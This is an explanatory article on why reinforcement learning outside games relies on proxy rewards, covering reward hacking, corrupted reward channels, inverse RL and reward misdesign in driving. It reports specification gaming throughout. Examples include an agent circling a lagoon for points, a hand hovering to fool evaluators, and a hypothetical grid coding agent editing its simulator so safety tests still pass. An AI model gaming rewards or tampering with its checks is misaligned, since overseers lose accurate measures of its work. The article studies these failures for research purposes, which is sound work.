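# Why reinforcement learning outside games must rely on proxy rewards

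## What a reward function does, and why a game can supply one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns by trial and error to increase a number called reward. Its best-known successes are in games, where such systems have beaten champions at Go and at the racing simulator Gran Turismo. Engineers have also used it to control plasma in fusion reactors and navigate atmospheric balloons, and AI companies use it to make language models better at mathematics and programming.

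Someone has to supply the reward. This is easy for Go, because the program that simulates the board can also work out who won. Most tasks outside games have no such program, so designers train on a substitute score that a computer can calculate, and the system may score well while doing the task badly. Mathewson (2024) points out in *The Reward Problem* that most research in the field assumes a meaningful reward is available at every moment. Humans could write those rewards because they had also written the environments, but Mathewson adds that "we do not program the world".

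### The learning loop

The learner is called the agent, and everything outside it is called the environment. At each step, the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called the policy. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the network so that actions followed by more reward become more probable.

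A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to an agent's behavior. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of systems that surprised them, gives the example of a home-cleaning robot that has to put away a mug. The robot might get a positive reward for placing the mug in the sink and a negative one for breaking it.

Training aims at more than the next reward. It aims at the return, which is the total reward over an episode (one game, say, or one attempt at a task), with later rewards usually counted for less:

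G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the first action, r₂ is the reward after the second, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot can leave the mug on a nearby shelf, for a reward of 1 now and 0 at the next step, or carry it to the sink, for 0 now and 2 at the next step. With γ = 0.9, the return is 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 for the shelf and 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for the sink, so training favours the sink. With γ = 0.4, the return for the sink is only 0.8, so training favours the shelf.

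This arithmetic doesn't measure tidiness. If the designer had carelessly set the shelf's reward at 2, the return would be 2 for the shelf and 1.8 for the sink, even at γ = 0.9, and a correctly working algorithm would train the robot to fill the shelves with dirty mugs.

### True reward, proxy reward and reward oracle

The true reward is the score that would rank every outcome exactly as the designer wants. Such a score may not exist, because a designer may have no settled preference between two outcomes, and two people who share a kitchen may have opposite preferences. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models the true reward as a function that gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1, and treats it as too complex to write out exactly in practice.

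A proxy reward is a computable score that designers use in training in place of the true reward. It may come from a formula, a program that checks outputs (a verifier) or a neural network trained on people's judgements (a reward model). Proxies lose information when they give the same score to outcomes of different worth. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the example of a flawed proxy that scores a valid mathematical proof and a fabricated argument the same. This loss is not always harmful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a single number can perfectly represent the ordering that a particular task requires.

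Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy reward in a way that does badly by the true reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes it in roughly the same way. Some researchers call it specification gaming. Despite the name, reward hacking doesn't require cunning. Often the algorithm has just optimised the objective as the designer wrote it.

A reward oracle is a procedure that gives the true reward of a situation on demand. It is global if it covers every situation the system could reach. Many sources of reward are not global. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) deals with systems that receive rewards during training but not after deployment. A homeowner can judge the rooms she walks through, but not ten million simulated ones. Coverage matters because training changes which situations the system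 reaches. A policy late in training may reach situations that the designer never imagined and the untrained policy never met, and a reward that is right only in familiar situations is unreliable there.

### Go as AlphaZero learned it

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, with no knowledge of the games beyond their rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that takes in the board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of how the game will end. Before each move in training, the program used the network to guide a search of 800 simulated lines of play. When a game ended, the program used the rules to score the final position as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. Training then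 moved the network's estimate towards that score and its move probabilities towards the moves the search had explored most.

The program repeated this over 21 million games of Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018) that a later version trained on Go for 13 days and won 61% of its games against its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero.

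Three facts gave AlphaZero a global reward oracle for Go. The first is that the rules determine who won. DeepMind had to choose a rule set, because Go's rule sets disagree in rare cases. It used the Tromp–Taylor rules, which, as Mathewson explains, give any game a well-defined score that a computer can calculate.

The simulator can also compute the result for any position that play can reach, with very little computation. A Go board is just 361 points in a computer's memory, and when a training game ran too long, the program stopped it and scored the board as it stood. This score gives the result of a finished game and does not forecast who will win from a half-played position. Forecasting is hard, and AlphaZero's network only estimates the outcome. Errors in those estimates do limited damage, because training keeps correcting them against exact results.

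The last fact is that DeepMind wanted the program only to win. It did not need the moves to be elegant or instructive, so the score captured everything it valued. In such a task, a strange way of winning is as good as a conventional one. In 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, placed a stone on the fifth line in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Convention allowed only the third or fourth line, and some Go players thought the operator had made a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues compare this move with the degenerate solutions that other systems have found by exploiting bugs. They argue that in a real-world task, a system can tell a brilliant surprise from a degenerate one only if it understands what its user intended.

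In AlphaZero's chess training, any game that passed a maximum length counted as a draw, so a player about to win such a game scored 0. Strictly, this made the training score a proxy for the real result, though a close one. It did no visible harm. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a world-champion chess program.

### A household robot, a summary and a medical treatment

A designer can write a reward rule for a household robot that takes little compute, such as counting the patches of floor that a sensor reads as clean, but the owner wants more than a clean reading. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) reduces the problem to a grid of 25 cells with four patches of dirt and one disposal bin. The simulated robot can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, one load at a time, or it can get a clean reading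 with less effort by covering the dirt with a rug. Its proxy reward counts every cell that does not read as dirty, including covered cells, while the true reward counts only dirt that reaches the bin.

The experimenters could write down the true reward because they had built a world where only one thing mattered. A real owner also wants the vase unbroken and the papers on the desk left in order, and could always add more to the list.

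A computer has access to the full text of both an article and its summary, but it has no rule that settles which of two summaries is better. One reader wants the main finding in a sentence, while another wants the caveats. Leike and colleagues write that the objective of real-world tasks is available only indirectly, through the user's intentions. Formulas for judging text do exist. The best known in translation is BLEU, which measures how much the wording overlaps with human translations. Leike and colleagues class it among the poor proxies that produce degenerate solutions when a system optimises them directly.

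For a medical treatment, the main difficulty is computing the reward. Suppose a doctor and patient agree to judge a treatment only by whether the patient is alive in five years. That criterion is as clear as a win at Go, but the result takes five years to observe. AlphaZero could also return to a position and try another move, but a doctor can't go back and see how the same patient would have done on a different treatment. A designer who needs millions of scores therefore uses a proxy that is available sooner, such as a blood-pressure reading. Even five-year survival is a simplification, since patients also care about pain and side effects.

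### When a game's own score is a proxy

A video game comes with rules and a simulator that takes little compute to run, but its score may not measure what the agent's designer wants. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes the standard example, a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Most people think the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers trained an agent on the score, assuming it would reflect finishing the race.

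The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. The agent still scored 20% more than human players on average.

The game computed this score exactly and without extra work, but it was the wrong quantity to reward. The track's layout also contributed to the problem. Dharna and colleagues think the agent probably would not have learned to circle forever on a track with no lagoon, or with the targets laid out a little differently. Whether a proxy is good enough therefore depends on the environment as well as the formula, and a designer who inspects only the formula can miss the problem.

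Designers sometimes need a proxy even when they can recognise the real goal perfectly. In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, the player's ultimate goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. A program can easily detect success, but success is so rare that agents learn almost nothing from it. Researchers therefore commonly train on the game's score, which also counts monsters killed, gold collected and levels descended. The score serves as a shaping reward, meaning extra reward for intermediate progress. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters there.

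### Imperfect simulators are a separate difficulty

Robotics has a second problem that is easy to confuse with a missing reward. Simulators only approximate friction, contact and sensor noise, so a policy that walks well in simulation may fall over on a real floor. More accurate physics would fix this but would not supply a reward. Even a perfect simulation of a kitchen, which would predict where every crumb lands, would not measure how well the result suits the owner.

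One StarCraft II project had faults in both its reward and its simulated environment. Its designers rewarded teams of agents for damage to the enemy's hit points or shields. Some enemy units regrow their shields, so the agents learned to let the shields recover and shoot them down again instead of destroying the units. After the researchers patched the reward, the agents found a way to break the simulator. Dharna and colleagues observe that a faulty reward generally needs a new scoring rule, while a faulty environment usually needs its bugs fixed or its constraints enforced. They concede that the boundary is fuzzy, because the reward and the environment together specify the task.

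### Optimisation pressure and KL divergence

Optimisation pressure is how hard and how widely training or search looks for behaviour with a higher proxy reward. Longer training raises it, and so does generating many candidate answers and keeping the one with the highest score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* explains that this pressure can make a proxy's rare errors common. Suppose that one answer in a thousand exploits a flaw that earns it the top score. A single answer chosen at random exploits the flaw 0.1% of the time. With the same proxy, the highest-scoring of 100 answers exploits it about 10% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 does so 63% of the time. Liu similarly warns in the course notes *Reward Learning* that a proxy can look accurate on a sample of test cases and still fail in training, because training moves the policy towards the places where the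 proxy may be least reliable.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures, here in bits, how far one probability distribution lies from another. To measure a fair coin against one that lands heads 90% of the time, we divide the fair coin's probability of each outcome by the biased coin's, take the logarithm to base 2, and average the results using the fair coin's probabilities. This gives 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.1), or about 0.74 bits. Two identical coins give zero. The order matters, since measuring the biased coin against the fair one gives about 0.53 bits. A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, so the same calculation measures how far training has moved it from the original model. Designers also use KL divergence to limit this change. In the method Liu describes, they subtract a multiple of it from the reward, so an answer earns less if training has made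 it much more probable than it was under the original model.

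## Theory: why the true reward cannot be fully written down or recovered

Theorists have found obstacles to three ways a designer might try to replace a proxy with the true reward: correcting errors in the signal, writing a more careful rule, and watching what people do. Some have also asked whether people's preferences are orderly enough for a true reward to exist. These results rest on assumptions, some of which fit real robots and language models much better than others.

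### A reward signal with unknown errors

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied an agent whose reward signal may be wrong. In their model, a true reward function Ṙ gives every state a number between 0 and 1. A corruption function C takes a state and its true reward and returns the number that the agent sees. The observed reward in state s is therefore

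R̂(s) = C(s, Ṙ(s))

C leaves the true reward unchanged where the signal is accurate. The signal can be inaccurate because of a broken sensor, a software bug, a badly chosen formula or an agent that has taken control of its own reward channel. In CoastRunners, C would raise the reward in the lagoon where the boat circled.

Everitt and colleagues measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than an agent that knew its environment from the start. An agent usually doesn't know which of many possible environments it is in, so they look at worst-case regret, meaning the regret in whichever environment is worst for that agent. Their No Free Lunch theorem covers the case where the possible rewards are evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1 and the agent can't rule out any true reward function or any corruption function. For any policy π, any starting state and any number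 of steps,

worst-case regret of π ≥ ½ × (highest worst-case regret of any policy)

So the best possible policy can at most halve the worst-case regret of the worst one.

Their example is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. Suppose the robot has 100 steps to spend either in the shower or baking cakes, and the sensor reads 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. The sensor may be working, in which case the owner wants the robot in the shower, or it may read backwards, in which case the owner wants cakes. Both explanations predict the same readings, so the robot can never tell which is right. If it spends all its time in the shower, its regret is 0 under the first explanation and 100 under the second. If it only bakes, its regret is 100 under the first and 0 under the second. The lowest regret it can guarantee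 is 50, half the worst possible, which it achieves by dividing its time equally.

The proof generalises this trick by taking any true reward function and replacing every reward r with 1 − r. Some corruption function gives the new world the same readings as the old one, so the agent behaves identically in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so doing well in one world means doing badly in the other.

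Everitt and colleagues call this result unsurprising. If any corruption is possible, the readings carry no information about the true reward, but in practice nobody knows that little. A robot's owner, for example, knows that water damages electronics and that few people want a robot in the shower.

They therefore tried stronger assumptions. Suppose the signal is wrong in at most two states, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and at least half of the doubtful states have a true reward of ½ or more. Even then, they constructed environments in which two kinds of agent do almost as badly as possible. One maximises the observed reward. The other treats the observed reward as evidence about the true reward, which it tries to maximise. With 100 doubtful states, both can lose 0.99 per step in the long run, out of a possible 1. The second agent fails because it cannot tell from its observations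 which states are corrupt. It settles in the state that looks best, which may be the worst, and avoids the best state because the observed reward there is so low.

An agent can avoid this problem if it gets feedback about states it isn't in. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so nothing contradicts the faulty reading in the shower. If the robot can ask about the shower while standing in the hall, the short circuit can't affect the answer. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the whole true reward function in a finite expected time if it can check each state either from a place known to be reliable or from enough different places. For example, if at most three places give false reports, reports from seven places are enough, because at least four must be correct and the agent can take a majority vote.

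This works when the fault is confined to particular places, but not when an owner makes the same mistake everywhere, because the majority vote will return the mistake. A designer therefore needs some independent knowledge of where and how the signal goes wrong to recover the true reward. Designers often have this knowledge when the error comes from a sensor, but it is harder to get when the error comes from a person's judgement.

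### How much a safe proxy has to specify

Even with accurate sensors, the designer would still have to specify the reward. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy derive the minimum information this requires. They consider proxies that score only outcomes, regardless of how the agent brought them about. In their model, the designer fixes the proxy in advance. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

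If a designer conveys preferences in a message of k bits, such as a hand-written formula or a collection of human judgements, a proxy built from that message can't contain more than k bits of information about the true reward. So if the proxy must contain at least a certain number of bits of that information, the message must be at least that long.

In their model, a result is catastrophic if the expected true reward falls below a chosen threshold. The threshold is lower than the value of an untrained policy, which is useless but harmless. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by a random neural network just falls over and lies there. But the threshold is higher than the value of maximising a random reward function with great skill. A superintelligent robot that did this might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

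In their example of a catastrophe, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy reward is higher when there are fewer outages and when the software passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could forbid both tricks after noticing them, but there are too many possible tricks to list beforehand.

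The paper's first theorem makes two assumptions about the true reward. The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and how good an outcome is has no bearing on whether the agent can bring it about. If a proxy keeps the expected true reward at or above the threshold V, then

I ≥ (1/p) × D(V, b)

Here I is the number of bits of information the proxy contains about the true reward. D is the KL divergence between two coin flips, the first landing heads with probability V and the second with probability b. The baseline b is the average true reward from maximising the best reward function that contains no information about the designer's wishes, plus half its standard deviation. The attainability p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. If some outcomes are easier to bring about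 than others, p is the chance for the easiest one.

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, D is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.3 bits. If attainability is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits.

The multiplication by a million is there because the designer needs contingency plans. The proxy has to rank a safe outcome highest among whichever outcomes turn out to be possible. This is like telling a friend what to order for you at a restaurant when neither of you has seen the menu. If each dish you name has a one in a million chance of being available, you would expect to name about a million dishes before reaching one the kitchen can serve.

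With these numbers, the message would be about 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photographs and short enough to be practical. At an attainability of one in a trillion, it would be about 290 gigabytes. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that a full description of one outcome might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

D, however, measures the information needed to pick out some safe outcome, not to describe one in full, and it grows slowly as safe outcomes become rarer. Cutting b from 0.01 to one in a million raises D only from 2.3 bits to 9. For D to reach terabytes, safe outcomes would have to be about as rare as watchable films among random patterns of pixels. That is conceivable if an outcome can be any sequence of data, but it is a much stronger premise than the theorem requires.

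The assumption of independence makes the bound larger too. Under this assumption, learning how bad it is to flood the kitchen doesn't help you judge how bad it is to flood the bathroom. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same true reward, and the rewards of different groups are independent. The formula is the same, except that p is now the chance of attaining any outcome in a group. If that chance is one in a thousand, the earlier calculation gives only 2,300 bits.

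They doubt that grouping helps much in practice, because they think similar outcomes tend to be attainable together or not at all. In the extreme case, a group is no easier to attain than any single member, and the bound does not change.

At the opposite extreme, a group contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one in a million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is about 63%, and the bound falls below 4 bits. A clean kitchen seems closer to this case. A robot may be unable to produce a particular arrangement of crumbs, but it can nearly always produce one that the owner would accept. The size of the bound therefore depends heavily on facts about preferences and environments that nobody has measured.

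Language models have already learned a great deal about what people like and dislike. Strictly, this knowledge doesn't lower the bound, because the theorem counts all the information about the true reward in the proxy, wherever it came from. But people have already supplied much of that information in the books and web pages used for training, and 290 kilobytes is a tiny fraction of that text. The knowledge also undermines the theorem's assumptions, because a model that predicts people will prefer a working grid to a blackout no longer treats all outcomes as draws from the same distribution.

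It is less clear whether the text covers the right cases. It describes ordinary kitchens and power grids at length but contains little about the strange outcomes that only a very capable agent could cause. A model could have far more than the minimum number of bits and still lack the ones that matter for those outcomes.

The theorem also applies only to a reward fixed in advance. Marklund and colleagues see promise in updating the proxy as the agent works, because the designer would then have to judge only the outcomes that come up, and the agent could ask about doubtful ones. This relies on the designer noticing a problem before it does serious harm. The theorem also assumes that the agent is an ideal optimiser. Marklund and colleagues prove separately that a more limited agent can do better than the untrained baseline even with a crude proxy.

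The information argument can be made without a theorem. A reward model may have to score a program that passes its tests by looking up answers it stored earlier. This could be sensible engineering or cheating, depending on what the user wanted. If the people who supplied the training judgements never considered such a case, the reward model must extrapolate, because it can't get a new judgement from them. Meanwhile, the policy can make millions of attempts and receive a score for each one, so it can learn as much as it needs about the reward model. The reward model's information about people is limited to the judgements they have time to give.

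This imbalance may take a long time to cause trouble. Judging an answer is often easier than producing one, so a modest number of judgements may cover most of what a policy does. Many exploits are also unambiguous. Anyone shown a coding agent that had edited its own safety tests would object. In such cases people can already tell that the behaviour is wrong, and the designer's task is to get that judgement into the training score.

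### Inferring reward from behaviour

A designer could try to infer what people want from what they do instead of writing it down, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes it as reversing the usual problem by starting with an agent's behaviour and looking for the reward function that explains it.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell presented early algorithms for inferring a reward function from observed behavior in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They also described the main difficulty, which they called degeneracy. Any observed policy is optimal under many reward functions, including a reward of zero everywhere, since every policy then earns the same return. More plausible reward functions can also fit the same behavior. For example, someone who always carries dirty mugs to the sink may want a clear table, enjoy the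 walk, or like the look of a full sink.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This excludes the zero reward, and a computer can solve the resulting problem efficiently. But it is a rule of thumb, and nothing guarantees that the person's real reward function is the one with the widest margin.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for instance, never changes which policy is best. More observation can remove much of the rest. If we move the sink next to the table, a person who wanted a clear table will use the shorter route, and a person who enjoyed the walk may still take the longer one. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) accept that watching an optimal agent in enough different environments resolves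 this kind of uncertainty, but they show that it doesn't for people who make mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a combination of a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, and it includes all of the person's skill, forgetfulness and bias. An observer can learn only the resulting policy, π = p(R). They prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces π.

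Suppose a man leaves his mug on the table every night. He may want a clear table and always forget, or he may like having the mug there. His behaviour would be the same either way. Putting a sink beside his chair and watching again would not tell us which he wants, because whatever he does, some planner (a model of how he turns wishes into actions) would make it consistent with either wish.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual way to choose among many, favours the wrong ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. One of the simplest explanations is that the man wants nothing and acts out of fixed habit. Another is that he is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what he does at each moment.

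Even if we choose the simplest explanation of a person's behavior, we can't tell whether she wants something or its opposite. For any explanation, we can reverse the sign of the reward function and have the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward function it receives. A woman who tries to keep her table clear can then be described as wanting a cluttered table and acting against that wish every day. The program for this explanation is hardly any longer than the original.

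A realistic explanation, by contrast, must describe human error in great detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete planner would have to include the size of every such effect for every person.

They conjecture, but don't prove, that realistic explanations are always more complicated, and they support this with examples and the long failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple method. The result also depends on the programming language, because someone could design one in which the correct explanation is very short. Neither weakness affects the earlier result that an observer who assumes nothing about the planner can't rule out any reward function. The limit that Everitt and colleagues proved for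 corrupted rewards applies here too.

Yet people work out what others want all the time, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions and think designers will have to build some into their systems.

A common assumption is that people are noisily rational, which means that the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. Under this model, people choose good actions most often and rarely make serious mistakes. It handles occasional slips well but regular ones badly, because a robot using it would conclude that a man who forgets his mug on the table every night wants it there.

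A language model may have learned better assumptions, since people often write things like "I keep forgetting to wash up". Taking such remarks at face value is itself a normative assumption, but a fairly safe one. The theorem rules out inferring people's wishes from behaviour alone, but useful inference is still possible with assumptions like this one.

### Inferring reward from feedback

Asking people to rate an agent's behaviour avoids some of this guesswork, but raters can misunderstand what they see. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching videos sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball, so training rewarded the hand for hovering there when the evaluators meant to reward grasping.

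Lang and Forré propose to model what the evaluator believed and to interpret the feedback as based on those beliefs. In their model, the return is a sum of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball, weighted by how much the evaluator cares about each one. The true return is calculated from the features that were actually present, while the feedback is based on those the evaluator thought were present.

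Suppose an evaluator rates one video 5, believing that the hand grasped the ball and did nothing else. The weight for grasping must then be 5. The evaluator rates a second video −3, believing that the hand grasped the ball and knocked over a lamp, so the weight for the lamp must be −8. With these weights, a computer can correctly give a return of 0 to a video in which the hand only hovered, even if the evaluator mistakenly believed that the hand grasped the ball and rated the video 5.

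If the camera never showed the lamp, however, any weight for the lamp would fit the evaluator's ratings. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs vary enough across all the videos to determine the return of everything that can happen in the environment.

Their calculation requires the designer to know which features matter to the evaluator, which features are really present and what the evaluator believes about each video. Lang and Forré write that we don't even have an explicit list of the features people use. As a preliminary proposal, they suggest adapting large pre-trained models to approximate one, because such models may already represent many of the concepts that people think in.

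### Whether a true reward exists

The arguments so far assume that a true reward exists. The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton stated this assumption in general form as the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows that a reward function can represent preferences between histories, meaning sequences of events, if and only if those preferences meet five conditions. The preferences also cover gambles in which chance decides which history occurs.

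The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

- Completeness: for any two options, you prefer one or consider them equally good.
- Transitivity: if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C.
- Independence: if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

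The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, is their own. If two histories begin with the same event, that event can shrink the difference in value between what follows, by a factor γ between 0 and 1, but it can't reverse the preference. Under all five conditions, the value u of a history that begins with event t and continues with h is

u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

This is the return defined earlier, except that the discount factor can vary between events. A Go program whose only objective is to maximize its chance of winning easily meets the conditions.

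Ordinary preferences can violate the fifth condition. Someone who likes variety wants rice today if they had pasta yesterday, and pasta if they had rice. No reward for today's dinner alone can express this, but the designer can easily fix the problem by including yesterday's dinner in the state. Bowling and colleagues note that the same kind of fix works for some goals that involve avoiding risk.

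Limits on averages are harder to accommodate. Suppose a taxi company wants the highest profit with an average of no more than one late passenger a day. Plan A earns 5 with no late passengers. Plan B earns 10 with two, which breaks the limit, so the company prefers A. Plan C is to stay in the garage, which earns nothing and makes nobody late. A coin toss between A and C earns 2.5 on average. A coin toss between B and C averages 5 in earnings and one late passenger, which is within the limit, so the company now prefers the toss that includes B. This reversal violates independence. The company could replace its limit with a fixed penalty for each late passenger, but it would be pursuing a different goal.

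Completeness is the condition people seem least likely to meet. Bowling and colleagues point out that having no preference is different from considering two options equally good, and they mention justice and mercy as values that may not be comparable. If a judge thought a just sentence and a merciful one were equally good, any slight improvement to one would make it the better choice, but often the judge would still be undecided.

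Experiments also show that people choose inconsistently. Bowling and colleagues reply that goals are separate from behaviour, so a person could have a consistent goal and pursue it badly. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but there is evidence that people are also inconsistent in what they say they value. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a standard puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also change how people describe their own values.

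Groups add another difficulty, because a reward function represents a single set of preferences. Three flatmates might disagree about where a robot should put the mugs. Anna's order of preference is sink, shelf, dishwasher. Ben's is shelf, dishwasher, sink, and Cara's is dishwasher, sink, shelf. Different majorities prefer the sink to the shelf, the shelf to the dishwasher, and the dishwasher to the sink. Although each flatmate's preferences are orderly, the majority preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity. The designer could weight each person's preferences and add them up, but no amount of data about the flatmates would show which weights are correct.

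Preferences also change. A couple who don't mind small objects on the floor will mind them once they have a baby. A designer could write a reward function that covers both periods, but would first have to predict the change and decide how much weight to give the couple's present wishes relative to their later ones.

These objections are strongest against the idea of one complete and permanent ranking, which a useful robot may not need. The flatmates can't agree where the mugs belong, but they all want the robot not to smash them, and it could do a good job with a reward that captured only what they agree on. Lang and Forré also show that theorists can do without the part of the hypothesis that requires a separate reward for each step, because their method scores a whole sequence of events at once.

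Even when all five conditions hold, the designer still has to find the reward function. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that constructs it by asking for comparisons between possible events. The algorithm is efficient in that the work grows only slightly faster than the number of observation-action pairs. But a camera with just 100 black-and-white pixels can produce about 10³⁰ different images, so the algorithm would ask for more comparisons than anyone could make.

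## Rewards written by hand from measurable quantities

Designers in robotics, driving and control usually write the reward themselves. They pick quantities that a sensor or simulator can measure, multiply each by a weight and add up the results. They can pick the wrong quantities, or weights that make the wrong trade-offs between them.

### From objectives to weights

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) gives a procedure for people who are not experts in reinforcement learning, using a car trip as its example. The designer lists everything that seems desirable and asks why each item matters. Avoiding traffic and construction saves time. Avoiding tolls and taking fuel-efficient routes saves money. Driving safely and smoothly prevents collisions and passenger discomfort. The designer stops when asking why no longer reveals a more basic reason, which in this example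 leaves four objectives: less time, lower cost, fewer collisions and less discomfort.

A computer can't measure discomfort directly, so the designer picks measurable results, called outcome variables, to stand in for the objectives. Shi and Knox use the trip's duration in seconds, its cost in dollars and a passenger satisfaction score. For collisions, they use peak acceleration or jerk (how quickly acceleration changes).

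Using peak acceleration could make a collision look like the better trip, because a heavy car may slow down less sharply when it hits a pedestrian than when it brakes hard to avoid one. Shi and Knox accept that a system may game an outcome variable. They recommend using several variables for the same objective, chosen so that a system can score well on all of them only by doing roughly what the designer wanted.

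The list may now be too long, because measurement costs money and some variables repeat the information in others. To shorten it, the designer draws a diagram of which variables affect which. If only tolls and fuel determine the trip's cost, the designer can measure those two and leave out the total. An algorithm then finds the cheapest set of variables that covers the whole list. This works only if the diagram is complete. If the designer forgot parking charges, the car could save fuel by waiting in an expensive car park.

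Finally, the designer sets the weights. Shi and Knox use a linear reward, which multiplies each outcome variable x by a weight w and adds the results:

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

They find the weights by asking people to choose between imaginary trips. Suppose someone prefers a 20-minute trip for $10 to a 30-minute trip for $6. Saving ten minutes is worth more than $4 to that person, or 40 cents a minute. If the person then refuses to pay $14 for the faster trip, a minute is worth less than 80 cents. The next question tests the midpoint, 60 cents. With two variables, each answer halves the remaining range, so ten questions narrow it about a thousandfold. The number of questions needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables.

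Shi and Knox consider it an advantage that the answers can never conflict, because each question covers something the earlier answers left open. But this also means that the method can't detect a mistake. If someone misreads the first question, the method permanently rules out the correct weights. Shi and Knox prove how many questions the method needs but don't test it on people.

### What a set of weights implies

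Suppose a designer gives a car 1 point per kilometre and deducts 50 for a crash. A car that crashes every 60 kilometres earns 60 − 50 = 10 points for each 60 kilometres. A parked car earns nothing, so the dangerous car scores higher. Driving and staying parked score the same at one crash every 50 kilometres. If the designer wants a car to stay parked unless it can drive 500,000 kilometres between crashes, the penalty has to be 500,000 points.

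In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving and studied ten of them closely, often writing to the researchers for missing details. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the return for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and for a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashed a higher return than the car that stayed parked.

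One driving reward gave up to 1 point per time step for speed and deducted 10 for a collision, so ten steps at top speed offset a crash. The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, gave 1 point for each metre of progress and deducted only 0.00002 for wrecking the car completely. A collision also ended the episode, so the car lost the points it could have gained on the rest of the route. That loss was almost the entire deterrent to crashing, and it shrank as the car neared its destination.

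The other two reward functions ranked the parked car above the certain crash, but they still allowed a great deal of risk. One, for crossing an intersection with a blocked view, gave 1 point for getting across and deducted 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every fifth of a second. A car that waited until the 60-second limit therefore scored −3. A car that crashed on three attempts out of ten would average 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, less a small deduction for driving time, so it would usually outscore the car that waited.

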